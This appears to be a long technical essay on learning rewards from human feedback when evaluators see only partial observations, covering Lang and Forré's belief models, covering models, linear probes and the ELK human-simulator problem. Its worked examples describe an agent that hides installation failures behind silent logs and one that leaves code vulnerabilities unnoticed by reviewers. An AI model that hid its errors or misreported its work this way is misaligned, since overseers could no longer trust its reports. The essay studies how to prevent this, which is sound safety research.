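A designer can infer people's beliefs without asking about them by letting people choose, showing them the full session, and letting them choose again. With β = 1, an evaluator prefers the silent log to an error message 88% of the time before seeing the full session. The rate falls to 27% if the evaluator learns that the log concealed a failure, and rises to 99% if they learn that the agent had merely skipped CUDA. These informed choices give the returns of the two explanations, −5 and 1. The earlier choices imply a return of −2 for the silent log, which is halfway between them, so the evaluator had assigned a probability of 0.5 to a concealed failure.

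Armstrong and Mindermann propose the same test for Alice, who could be observed in hands where she knew Bob's cards. They add that the test works only because observers already assume a lot about what people are like. Here the main assumption is that learning the outcome changes the evaluator's beliefs but not their values. But someone who has just discovered that a log was misleading may be angrier than they would be on reflection, and the learner would count that anger as part of the return.

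Emotional reactions might serve as a second rating that is easier to collect. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people could tell what someone wanted from that person's reaction to an outcome, whether or not the person had expected or caused it.

Showing evaluators the outcomes also changes what they expect, so the suspicion the learner has just measured may not apply to their next choices. It would be better to collect all the uninformed choices first and show the outcomes at the end of the session.

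If a second group of evaluators sees full sessions from the start, nobody has to choose twice. Lang and colleagues mention this as an alternative to modelling beliefs, citing work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose on how best to balance a few expensive, fully informed labels against many cheap, partly informed ones. In the installer example, about 20 informed comparisons of a hidden failure with an open one would put the 1-point gap between them two standard errors from zero.

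In a problem this small, the learner could discard the labels from evaluators who saw only the log. Those labels become useful when there are many kinds of hidden failure and the budget covers informed labels for only a few. Suppose informed labels for CUDA show that evaluators have a suspicion of 0.5. If evaluators rate a silent log for another package 2 points below a known skip, the learner can use the same suspicion to infer that a hidden failure there is 4 points worse than the skip, without showing anyone the full session.

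This relies on the assumption, which Shah and colleagues call strong, that people reason the same way about similar tasks. If evaluators trust the other package's installer more, and their suspicion there is only 0.25, the true difference is 8 points and the learner's estimate is half that. A designer could guard against this by spreading the informed labels over many packages instead of concentrating them on one, so that such differences show up.

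### Evaluators with different access

Sometimes nobody can see the full session, but some evaluators can see more than others. This difference can be enough to infer beliefs and preferences together if the designer knows how informative the extra evidence is. Suppose one group sees only the log, and another also sees a warning light that is four times as likely to come on after a hidden failure as after a skip. When the light is on, a Bayesian in the second group multiplies the odds of a hidden failure by four. Even odds become 4 to 1, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.8.

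The first group then sees the silent log as 3 points worse than a skip, and the second group sees it as 4.8 points worse. The ratio of these gaps is 1.6, and by Bayes' rule it should equal 4 / (1 + 3s). The only solution is s = 0.5, which gives d = 6. No one saw what happened, and the learner did not know either group's beliefs in advance.

The method is sensitive to how people use evidence. If evaluators treat the light as only twice as likely after a failure, their suspicion rises to 0.67 and the log looks 4 points worse to them. A learner that still assumes a factor of four infers s = 0.67 and d = 4.5. It then estimates that a hidden failure is worth −3.5, which is better than an open one, so the agent suppresses errors. Even a small third group that saw the full session could expose the mistake.

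The groups must also have the same values. If the people who see the warning light care more about hidden failures, the learner will wrongly attribute that difference to their beliefs. Assigning people to the groups at random would make such differences unlikely in large groups. Showing each person the light with some logs and not others would make it possible to compare each person's evaluations with and without it, though people might then start to wonder what its absence means.

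## Modelling beliefs about features instead of whole trajectories

An evaluator who reads a long installation log forms a few impressions, not a probability for every sequence of machine states that could have produced it. The evaluator might think that the drivers are probably installed, that CUDA may have failed, and that the agent may have covered up the failure. Lang and Forré build their belief model from such impressions. They describe a trajectory by its features, which are the properties that matter to the evaluator, and a belief by how strongly the evaluator thinks each feature is present.

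### The four parts of the model

A belief model in this sense has four parts:

- the feature set F, which lists the properties
- the ontology λ, which gives each trajectory ξ the true strength of every feature
- the feature belief function ε, which gives each observation o the strengths the evaluator believes in after seeing it
- the space V of allowed rewards, where a reward R assigns one number to each feature. (This V is unrelated to the value of a state.)

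The return of a trajectory and the evaluator's feedback on an observation are then

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ and G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

The angle brackets mean that we multiply each feature's strength by its reward and add up the results. The two formulas differ only in the feature strengths. Both use the same R, because the evaluator's values don't depend on how much they saw.

Four features are enough to describe the installer example.

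| | Drivers installed | CUDA works | Attempt failed | Failure hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward R* | 1 | 10 | −5 | −1 | |
| CUDA installed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| CUDA skipped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Open failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| *Belief after a silent log* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

The last row belongs to ε and the four above it to λ. The totals match the returns used so far, and the silent log is again worth −2. Each log needs only four numbers, however many commands the agent issues.

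Feature beliefs can also represent confusions that a belief matrix can't. In this example, CUDA never installs without the drivers, but an evaluator who doesn't know this might read an empty log and think that CUDA works anyway. No mixture of the eight possible trajectories has that combination of features, but the feature model can represent it as the list (0, 1, 0, 0).

### Trajectory beliefs as a special case

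The model of Lang and colleagues fits the same scheme if each trajectory is its own feature. The ontology then gives trajectory ξ a strength of 1 for the feature "is ξ" and 0 for all others. The believed strengths after an observation are the row B(ξ | o), the reward of each feature is the return of that trajectory, and V contains the returns that state rewards can produce. The feedback formula is again Σ B(ξ | o) · G(ξ).

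A designer can choose how finely to describe what happened, from whole trajectories down to a handful of properties. The expected counts of single steps, which replaced the rows of B earlier, lie between these two, with each step as a feature.

### What the feedback leaves open

The linear map Λ turns a reward into returns, and the linear map E turns it into feedback. As matrices, Λ has a row λ(ξ) for each trajectory and E has a row ε(o) for each observation. In the basic version of the theory, the evaluator reports an exact number G_O(o) for every observation, and the learner looks for rewards in V that would have produced the same numbers.

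Suppose R′ is such a reward. Then E·R′ = E·R, so the difference R′ − R lies in ker E, the set of reward changes that alter no feedback. It also lies in V, provided V is closed under addition and scaling. The corresponding returns differ by Λ·(R′ − R), so the ambiguity is

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

If each trajectory is its own feature, Λ changes nothing and E equals B, so the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues found remains. With a short list of features, Λ matters more. A change to a feature's reward may go undetected because the evaluator never believes the feature is present. But if no trajectory has the feature either, Λ maps the change to zero, so it does no harm.

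A belief model is complete when the ambiguity contains only zero. Lang and Forré prove that a model is complete if the believed features, taken over all observations, span the true features of every trajectory:

λ(ξ) ∈ span{ε(o) : o any observation}, for every trajectory ξ.

In words, it must be possible to build each trajectory's true feature list by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists the evaluator believed in. For example, if λ(ξ) = 2·ε(o) − ε(o′), then G(ξ) = 2·G_O(o) − G_O(o′), so the learner can calculate the return of ξ from the feedback on o and o′, even if no one ever judged ξ correctly.

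The installer shows how this works. The hidden failure has the features (1, 0, 1, 1), which nobody ever believes in outright. But if we double the belief after a silent log and subtract the drivers, we get

2 × (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 1, 1).

The drivers are worth the difference between an open failure with them and one without, −4 − (−5) = 1. So the hidden failure is worth 2 × (−2) − 1 = −5, which is correct. The values of the other trajectories are easier to work out, and the model is complete.

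The same example left two free splits when the belief was about trajectories. The short list of features rules out the false alternatives by assumption, though the feedback hasn't improved much. An open success and a silenced one have the same features, so their returns must be equal. A session in which the agent did nothing has no features, so its return must be zero, which settles the split between skipping CUDA and hiding a failure. Both assumptions are true of this evaluator, but a different evaluator might object to suppressed errors even when the installation succeeds, and these four features couldn't represent that.

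### Four children's stories

Lang and Forré illustrate the calculation with four children's stories. The evaluator's feedback on them is (−3, 1, 0, 4), and the learner infers rewards of (−2, 2, 1, −1) for four features. To follow the arithmetic, suppose the features are cruelty, humour, a moral and long-windedness, and that the evaluator believes the stories have them in these strengths:

| | Cruelty | Humour | Moral | Long-windedness | Feedback |
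|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Story 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Story 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Story 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Stories 1 and 2 differ only in that one is cruel and the other funny, so humour is worth 4 points more than cruelty. Story 3 has both and scores 0, so they cancel, which gives 2 for humour and −2 for cruelty. Subtracting cruelty's −2 from story 1's score leaves −1 for long-windedness. In story 4, humour accounts for 2 of the 4 points and the moral for the other 2. The moral has a strength of 2, so it is worth 1 point per unit of strength.

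This calculation does not require the evaluator to be right about the stories. Suppose they read story 4 in a hurry and missed a cruel scene near the end. Its true features are (1, 1, 2, 0) and its true return is 2, but the evaluator still gives it 4. A naive learner that detects the cruelty has to fit the score of 4 to the true features. The rewards for cruelty and humour cancel, so it attributes all 4 points to the moral and values it at 2 per unit, twice the correct figure. It would then prefer a cruel story with a strong moral to a funny but long-winded one, although the evaluator would value the cruel story at 0 and the funny one at 1. A belief-aware learner uses the features that the evaluator thought were there and gets all four rewards right.

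Small errors in the ratings also have little effect on the inferred rewards. If the evaluator gave story 1 a score of −2 instead of −3, no inferred reward would change by more than half a point, because the evaluator's beliefs about the four stories are very different. If two of the stories had almost the same believed features, their scores would have to be far more exact.

### A reviewer who never notices a vulnerability

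In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reviews code and never notices a security vulnerability. The believed strength of that feature is then 0 in every observation, so its reward never affects the feedback, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the true one.

Suppose a working program is worth 6 points to the reviewer, readable code 2 points and a vulnerability −10. The reviewer sees three programs that work. One is hard to read and gets 6. The other two are readable and get 8 each, although one of these contains a vulnerability and has a true return of −2. The learner can infer the 6 and the 2, but none of its equations contains the reward for vulnerabilities. If it happened to assign them +10, it would estimate the vulnerable program's return at 18 and train the agent to write more programs like it.

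That outcome is possible but not the most likely. If training starts with every reward at zero, the reward for vulnerabilities stays there because the gradient never changes it. The agent would then be indifferent to vulnerabilities, and would leave them in whenever this made the code a little more readable. A designer could rule out positive rewards for vulnerabilities, but this would still allow a reward of zero.

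Now suppose the reviewer recognises a vulnerability in just one more program, which works but is hard to read, and gives it −4. The learner solves

6 + x = −4, so x = −10.

The learner can infer the reward for all vulnerabilities from one that the reviewer recognised. The reviewer gave a score of 8 to the program with the missed vulnerability. Because the learner models what the reviewer believed, it can use the 8 as evidence about the value of working, readable code and still score the program at −2.

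A naive learner would treat the missed vulnerabilities as evidence that the reviewer doesn't mind them. If the reviewer misses nine and notices one, and the other rewards are already correct, the best-fitting reward for a vulnerability is the average of nine zeros and one −10, which is −1. The agent would then accept a vulnerability in exchange for readable code, which has a reward of 2. Naive learning gets worse as the reviewer errs more often, while belief-aware learning has less data to learn from but doesn't become biased.

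### Evaluators may err often, but not always

Lang and Forré conclude that evaluators must sometimes notice each kind of flaw. This is a much weaker requirement than reliable judgement, and it is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone supervising a system that is better than they are at the task. It also helps in deciding where to spend effort, because a single reviewer who is good at finding one kind of flaw can contribute more than many who are fairly good at judging everything else.

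The mathematics requires even less than the lesson suggests, because the reviewer only has to believe that the program contains a vulnerability. If the reviewer flags a harmless line as a vulnerability and marks the program down to −4, the learner gets the same equation and the same answer.

A reviewer who occasionally recognises a vulnerability provides more information about its reward than one who is always slightly suspicious. Suppose one reviewer recognises one vulnerability in ten, and a second gives every vulnerable program a 10% chance of being vulnerable. Their average belief is the same. But if each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, ten reviews of vulnerable programs by the first give the reward for vulnerabilities to within about 1 point, while ten by the second give it only to within about 3. Each of the second reviewer's scores reflects only a tenth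 of that reward, so the learner has to multiply the scores by ten, which also multiplies the error.

The reviewer also has to notice each flaw separately. Suppose they suspect a vulnerability only in programs that have no tests. The learner can then infer how bad the two flaws are together, but not how bad each one is. It could attribute all of the harm to the missing tests, and the agent would then write tests and leave the vulnerabilities in.

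One proposed remedy for unreliable feedback is to ask annotators only questions they can easily answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists this among current proposals but describes its practicality and scalability as unclear. By the completeness theorem, easy questions are enough if they cover every feature. For example, annotators could evaluate short programs with obvious vulnerabilities, and the learner could apply the same reward to subtle vulnerabilities in long programs. If none of the easy programs had vulnerabilities, the feedback would be perfectly accurate but would leave the reward for vulnerabilities undetermined.

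A harder case is a flaw that no reviewer would recognise in any program, because the attack that exploits it is new. Whether the theorem covers this flaw depends on how the designer defines the features. If "lets an attacker in" is one feature, a reviewer who recognises a familiar kind of attack has already revealed that feature's reward, but if each kind of attack is a separate feature, the reward for the new kind remains undetermined. Broad features make completeness easier to achieve, but they assume that the evaluator cares equally about everything a feature includes.

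### Is value linear in the features?

The formulas assume that each feature adds the same amount to the reward whatever else is true. But a vulnerability might lower the reward by 10 points in a public web service and by nothing in a script that runs once on the reviewer's own computer. If the training data contains equally many of each, a linear model with one feature for vulnerabilities learns a weight of −5. The agent then wastes effort avoiding vulnerabilities in the scripts, and would accept one in the web service for a gain of 6 points.

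The designer can fix this by adding a feature for "vulnerability in a public service", which makes the value linear again. The installer example already has such a feature, since "failure hidden" requires both a failure and a suppressed error message. But the learner then needs to know what probability the evaluator gives the combination, and it can't work this out from the probabilities of the separate properties alone. Suppose that after a silent log, the evaluator gives a failure and suppressed errors a probability of 0.5 each, and thinks that either both happened or neither did. The combination then also has a probability of 0.5. A learner that multiplied the two probabilities would use 0.25, and would infer a penalty of 2 points for hiding a failure when the correct penalty is 1.

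Twenty properties that are either present or absent have more than a million possible combinations. If each combination gets its own feature, any return that depends only on these properties is linear in the features, but the model is nearly as large as the belief matrix it was supposed to replace. Modelling beliefs about features will therefore work best where a few combinations account for most of what the evaluator cares about.

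A linear model also can't distinguish probability from degree. A believed strength of 0.5 can mean a 50% chance of a severe data leak or certainty of a leak half as severe, and the formula gives both the same value. The model can't represent an evaluator who would tolerate the smaller leak but not the 50% chance of the severe one, unless the severe leak is made a separate feature.

### Does anyone know the features?

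Lang and Forré list linearity as one limit of their theory. Another is that the learner has to know exactly which features matter, how strongly the evaluator believed in each, and how strongly each is actually present.

Leaving out a feature can reverse the sign of an inferred reward. Suppose the reviewer also values fast programs at 15 points, but speed isn't on the designer's list, and the only program with a recognised vulnerability is fast. The reviewer gives it 6 + 15 − 10 = 11 points. The learner solves 6 + x = 11 and concludes that each vulnerability is worth 5 points instead of −10.

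A short list has an advantage over a belief matrix here, because with three or four unknown rewards and hundreds of reviewed programs, the equations usually contradict each other if an important feature is missing. If the reviewer recognises a second vulnerability in a slow program and gives it −4, no single reward fits both scores, and the designer learns that something is wrong. But the designer won't notice if the learner overstates every belief in a vulnerability by a factor of two, because it then infers −5 instead of −10 and still fits the feedback perfectly, just as higher suspicion could offset lower severity in the installer example.

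The error analysis in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* applies to any method that estimates the learner's own beliefs to a given accuracy. With a similar result for evaluators' feature beliefs, a designer would know how accurate ε has to be, which would be more useful than knowing that exact beliefs are enough.

The ontology may be the hardest part to supply. Knowing that a vulnerability lowers the score by 10 points helps train the agent only if some program can tell which of the agent's outputs are vulnerable. A designer who has such a program would often do better to show its findings to the reviewer and get better feedback directly. Feature beliefs are more useful when the findings arrive after the feedback, or when the review is done and too expensive to repeat. They would also help if a system could measure a feature internally but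 couldn't explain it to a person.

Lang and Forré reduce the need for an exact model with covering belief models, which only have to be able to express whatever return and feedback the evaluator's true model can.

### From exact scores to choices

People rarely give exact scores on a fixed scale. In an appendix, Lang and Forré consider the case where people choose between observations instead. These choices depend only on differences between scores, so a reward change that raises the feedback on every observation by the same amount does not affect the choices.

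When the features are whole trajectories, such a change can be a constant added to every return, which is harmless. With a short list of features, it can be harmful. In the story example, rewards of (0, 4, 2, 1) raise all four scores by 4 points, so they predict the same choices as the true rewards, but they no longer penalise cruelty and they reward long-windedness.

The installer is affected too. Suppose we add c points to the reward for each of three features: a working CUDA, a failed attempt and a hidden failure. Every log then gains c points, including a silent one, where the evaluator's even odds give 0.5c + 0.5c. But the return of a hidden failure rises by 2c, while that of an open failure rises by only c. A hidden failure starts out 1 point worse than an open one, so the agent hides its errors for any c above 1. This brings back the ambiguity between skipping CUDA and hiding a failure,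 which exact scores had removed.

One well-chosen observation removes the ambiguity in each case. A blank page has none of the four story features, so it scores 0 under every reward, and comparing the stories with it determines their scores. In the installer example, the evaluator could compare the logs with a session in which they know the agent did nothing.

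## Using a foundation model to stand in for the evaluator's beliefs

A designer who writes a feature belief model by hand has to list everything the evaluator cares about and estimate how strongly the evaluator believes in each item after every log. A foundation model, the kind of large neural network behind a chatbot, already turns each input into a list of numbers called activations. There are usually thousands of activations, and few correspond to anything a person could name, but Lang and Forré propose using them as the features. They justify this with a theorem about stand-in models that differ from the evaluator's true belief model but can still express the same returns and feedback.

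### What a covering model guarantees

The stand-in has its own features, with an ontology λ̂, a feature belief function ε̂ and a space V̂ of allowed rewards. It covers the evaluator's belief model if every reward R in V has a counterpart R̂ in V̂ with

⟨λ̂(ξ), R̂⟩ = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ for every trajectory ξ, and

⟨ε̂(o), R̂⟩ = ⟨ε(o), R⟩ for every observation o.

The same R̂ has to satisfy both equations, so one set of numbers must reproduce both the evaluator's returns and their feedback.

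Lang and Forré prove in Theorem 3.2 that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. They also prove that if the covering model is complete, every reward in V̂ that fits the feedback gives the true return G, so the learner can recover G without anyone knowing the evaluator's actual features or beliefs.

The proof of the second conclusion starts from the fact that the stand-in covers the true model, so some R̂ in V̂ gives both the observed feedback and G. If the learner finds another reward that fits the feedback, the difference between the two rewards doesn't affect the feedback. In a complete model, such a difference doesn't affect the return either, so the learner's reward also gives G.

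A designer can check completeness by examining only the stand-in, but checking coverage requires some knowledge of the evaluator. The theorem also doesn't make a stand-in easy to find. For example, a model whose only feature is "goodness" would reproduce this evaluator's returns and feedback exactly if the feature's strength equaled the return in each trajectory and the evaluator's score in each observation. But nobody could build that model without already knowing the returns, and a stand-in is useful only if it is easier to specify than G itself.

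### Translating between two sets of features

Lang and Forré also give a sufficient condition for coverage. There must be a linear translation L from the stand-in's features to the evaluator's that works for both trajectories and beliefs:

L·λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and L·ε̂(o) = ε(o).

In the installer example, the evaluator's features included "attempt failed" and "failure hidden". Suppose the stand-in instead has separate features for an open failure and a hidden one.

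| | Drivers installed | CUDA works | Open failure | Hidden failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward R̂* | 1 | 10 | −5 | −6 | |
| Open failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| *Belief after a silent log* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |

We translate by adding the two kinds of failure to get "attempt failed" and copying the last feature to get "failure hidden". After a silent log, the translated belief is 0.5 for each, which matches the evaluator's belief. The totals are also correct, although the two models divide the penalty for hiding differently.

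The translation only has to exist. The learner never computes it, because it fits R̂ directly to the feedback.

The second equation is harder to satisfy. If the stand-in assigned a hidden failure a strength of 0.9 after a silent log, the translation would still work for trajectories but not for beliefs. The agent would then hide its errors, as it did when the learner overestimated the evaluator's suspicion.

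Adding features makes coverage more likely but completeness harder. If the stand-in splits "CUDA works" into an open and a silenced success, the translation can recover the original feature by adding the two together. But if the evaluator considers both equally likely after a success message, the learner can't tell how to divide the 10 points between them. The designer could restore completeness by allowing only rewards that assign the same value to both successes.

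### A hand, a button and a view from below

Lang and Forré illustrate such a restriction with a hand and a button that start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. The hand acts three times, and each time it either tries to move one square or presses. A press is worth 1 point if the hand is on the button and 0 otherwise.

The evaluator watches from below, so they can see which column the hand and the button are in but not which row. They see presses, but they see an attempt to move only if the hand changes column. They don't care about the orientation of the scene, so only three kinds of press matter to them: on the button, beside it (including directly above or below), and diagonally across from it.

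The learner knows that only presses can have value, and has to find a reward for each kind. Three clips are enough.

| What the evaluator sees | Expected presses across | Expected presses beside | Expected presses on the button | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three presses in the other column | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No visible change, then two presses in the other column | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| No visible change, a move to the button's column, then a press | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

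The fractions come from the first, invisible action. From a corner, two of the four possible moves hit a wall, one changes the row and one changes the column. The evaluator would have seen a change of column, so they assign a probability of 2/3 to hitting a wall and 1/3 to changing the row. The first clip shows that a press across from the button is worth 0. The second then gives 0 for a press beside it, and the third gives 1 for a press on it.

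A designer who doesn't know that the evaluator thinks in these three categories could give every combination of positions and action its own feature, for a total of 80. This stand-in covers the evaluator's model. It is also complete if the designer allows only rewards that are zero for moving and stay the same when the grid is rotated or reflected.

Without the symmetry requirement, the reward is ambiguous again. The learner can add 2 points for pressing directly to the left of the button in the top row and subtract 2 points for the same press in the bottom row. The two presses look identical from below, and the evaluator considers them equally likely, so the feedback doesn't change. An agent that starts at the bottom left, with the button at the top right, would then move up and press twice beside the button. It would expect 4 points, compared with 1 for pressing the button, but would actually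 receive none.

The symmetry requirement helps only if it is true. If the evaluator preferred the top row, the restricted stand-in would no longer cover their model. A foundation model has far more features than this grid, and it is less obvious which restrictions on its rewards would be both true and strong enough.

### Fitting a probe to one representation and reading another

The practical proposal uses two versions of a foundation model. One represents what happened, and the other represents what the evaluator thought had happened.

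1. Choose a capable foundation model that can read whole trajectories. Use its internal activations, not its written output, as λ̂(ξ).
2. Adapt the model so that its activations represent an observation as the evaluator would understand it. This version supplies ε̂(o).
3. Collect the evaluator's scores for many observations.
4. Run the adapted model on each observation and fit a weight for every activation, so that the weighted sum ⟨ε̂(o), R̂⟩ matches the evaluator's score. Such a set of weights is called a linear probe.
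5. Keep the weights fixed and attach them to the capable model. The estimated return of a full trajectory is ⟨λ̂(ξ), R̂⟩.
6. Train the policy on these returns.

The enormous size of the belief matrix is no longer a problem, because the learner only has to run the models on the observations and trajectories it needs.

The first model has to be very capable. Lang and Forré imagine showing it the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The evaluator cares whether a mathematical claim is true, so a model that can't determine whether the hypothesis is true lacks information needed for the translation to the evaluator's features.

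Completeness is also hard to achieve. It holds if the adapted model's activations for the rated observations span the capable model's activations for every trajectory. If those activations vary in 4,000 independent directions, the designer needs at least 4,000 suitably varied observations to meet this condition. A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so no stand-in can make up for a reviewer who never notices any vulnerability.

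### Three ways to imitate the evaluator

Lang and Forré call the second step the most speculative part of their proposal, and suggest three ways to carry it out.

The simplest method is to use the same model for both representations but, while fitting the probe, show it only what the evaluator saw. In the installer example, the model would read logs during fitting and full sessions afterwards. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that in ordinary RLHF the reward model reads full sessions from the start. Lang and Forré recommend this method for early experiments, in settings where the missing information is absent from the observation and greater intelligence would not help anyone infer it.

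The model and the evaluator can see the same log and still have different expectations. If the model thinks hidden errors are much more likely when the log is silent than the evaluator did, the agent can again learn to hide its errors, so the model's policy prior still has to match the evaluator's.

The theory requires the activations for a silent log to lie halfway between those for a skip and those for a hidden failure, but the model may also represent uncertainty with a separate feature for "outcome unclear". The probe would then give that feature a weight of −3, which fits the log's score of −2. A full session has a clear outcome, so it doesn't activate this feature. If no log activated the hidden-failure feature either, that feature's weight stays at zero, and a hidden failure is scored at 1, the same as skipping CUDA. Suppressing errors then appears to average 6 points, against 3.5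 for open logging.

Restricting what the model sees doesn't help when the evaluator saw everything but didn't understand it, as when a reviewer misses a vulnerability in code on their screen. For such cases, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model with an instruction such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or training it further to do this. But this might change only the model's output, so that it writes that the program looks safe while its activations still represent the vulnerability. The probe would then treat the reviewer's high score as approval of a vulnerability, which is the same mistake as in naive learning.

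The third suggestion is to use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished. It would be less capable and might share some of the evaluator's blind spots, but its weaknesses may not match the evaluator's. For example, a half-trained model might miss an obvious joke in a story and still recognise a vulnerability that most reviewers overlook.

Another problem with checkpoints is that the same probe weights have to work in both models. Suppose training swaps the positions of two features, so that the early model stores "hidden failure" where the final model stores "open failure", and vice versa. The probe learns the correct penalties of 6 and 5 points from the early model, but applies them to the wrong failures in the final model. An open failure is now worth −5 and a hidden one −4, so the agent no longer has a reason to log openly. The fit to the evaluator's scores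 would not reveal this. Fine-tuning can also move features, though a short run probably moves them less.

### What comparisons take away

The procedure so far uses exact scores. With comparisons instead, the learner can fit the probe by logistic regression, but this determines the scores only up to a constant. In the installer example, such a constant was enough to make the agent hide its errors.

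Lang and Forré prove that the constant is harmless for what they call balanced models, in which feature strengths add up to the same total for every trajectory and to the same total for every observation. Probabilities have this property, but the activations of foundation models usually don't. They leave open the empirical question of how much harm this does. Comparisons with a session in which the evaluator knows that nothing happened would again determine the constant, if the designer knows that session's score.

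### The human simulator as a component

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a closely related problem in which a system fails if it imitates the evaluator. In the paper's example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video can also look good if a plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

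The prediction depends on what happens to the diamond, so the predictor must in some sense contain that information. The researchers want to train a reporter, a part added to the predictor, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to know the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human concepts, and so answers truthfully. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match unless the camera misleads people about what happened. If the training data contains any human mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them.

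Lang and Forré deliberately include a human simulator in their procedure. This simulator, the adapted model, is meant to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes, because the evaluator's scores depend on them. The capable model serves as the direct translator, since the learner uses it to score what really happened. An evaluator's mistake that would push a reporter towards the wrong answer can be used as evidence about the evaluator's values, as long as the simulator makes the same mistake.

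The vault example also shows what a linear translation might look like. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a predictor that tracks what is at every position in space, while a person thinks only in terms such as "inside the vault". If the predictor has a separate feature for the diamond being at each position, the person's feature for the diamond being inside the vault is the sum of the predictor's features for positions inside it. Other human concepts may be harder to express as sums.

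Separating the two roles does not fully solve the old problem. A capable model that reads a full session probably also represents how the session's log will look to an evaluator. Suppose both versions of the model have this as a fifth feature, measured in points, and its strength is −2 both for a silent log and for a full session in which the agent hid a failure. A probe could then fit every score perfectly by giving this feature a weight of 1 and all the others 0. The probe would assign −2 to a hidden failure when attached to the capable model, which is the naive answer.

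The correct probe fits equally well, so this stand-in is not complete and the theorem gives no guarantee. Ordinary training would favour the wrong probe, because gradient descent that starts at zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The squares of the correct weights (1, 10, −5 and −6) sum to 162, while the wrong probe's single weight of 1 gives a sum of 1. Training would end at a mixture that gives a hidden failure a value of −2.02. If the model represented appearance only a tenth as strongly, the value would be about −3.1, which is still better than that of an open failure.

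Scores from evaluators who saw the full session would help if the fifth feature describes how the log looks. Those evaluators would give a hidden failure −5, which the wrong probe can't explain. Their scores would not help if the feature describes how the session looks to whoever is scoring it, because the feature's strength would then also be −5.

A designer might instead favour probes that give different scores to sessions with the same log. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss the similar idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the outcomes a person would consider possible. In the installer example, it would report a hidden failure after half of the silent logs, whatever had happened. A linear probe is probably too simple to do this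 well, but it could still vary its scores based on irrelevant details such as session length.

### Do models that imitate people share their mistaken beliefs?

The proposal works only if the adapted model's activations contain the evaluator's mistake. Lang and Forré acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, and separately Collin Burns and colleagues, found that a probe can sometimes detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) also looks for patterns in activations that indicate the truth when the output is misleading. The property that makes such probes work would undermine the use of a prompted model as a stand-in for the evaluator, because its activations would still contain the truth along with the imitated mistake.

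Lang and Forré cite Centaur, a foundation model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained in 2024 to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. Its internal representations could also predict people's neural activity during the same task. This is encouraging because it is evidence about the model's internal representations as well as its answers. But a representation can help predict brain activity without containing the particular false belief that led someone to approve a bad program.

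Later critics dispute what Centaur shows about human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could model almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that the comparison between Centaur and people mostly concerns outputs, and that similar behaviour does not establish similar processing because two systems can compute the same function in entirely different ways. The paper also discusses assessing artificial systems by their structure as well as their function.

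These objections weaken the claim that Centaur is a theory of the mind more than they weaken Lang and Forré's proposal. The proposal requires that a fixed linear translation would recover the person's beliefs from the stand-in's activations. A network could meet that requirement even if it works very differently from a human mind.

The critics' point about outputs still matters, because accurate predictions of every score an evaluator gives can't establish that a fine-tuned model represents the evaluator's beliefs correctly, for the same reason that comparisons alone couldn't separate suspicion from severity.

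Evidence about the beliefs themselves would be more useful. Researchers could ask people what they think happened in a set of misleading logs, then check whether a probe trained on clear cases finds the same mistaken beliefs in the adapted model. None of the studies above tests this directly.

### Are human concepts linearly readable?

The other empirical premise is that a weighted sum of activations can express what evaluators care about. Lang and Forré cite a large body of work that finds human concepts in this form, especially work on sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often describe what activates such a feature, so a sparse autoencoder resembles an explicit version of the translation L.

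Results from 2025 are less favourable to sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features with probes trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and repeated their core tests with Llama-3.1-8B. They expected the interpretable features to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples. On average, the sparse-autoencoder probes did worse than plain logistic regression in all four situations.

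They also tested whether adding the sparse-autoencoder probe to five standard methods would improve results. With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose the probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

These results count against sparse autoencoders but not against the premise. Logistic regression on the raw activations is also a linear probe, which is the kind the proposal uses. If anything, the results suggest using the raw activations directly.

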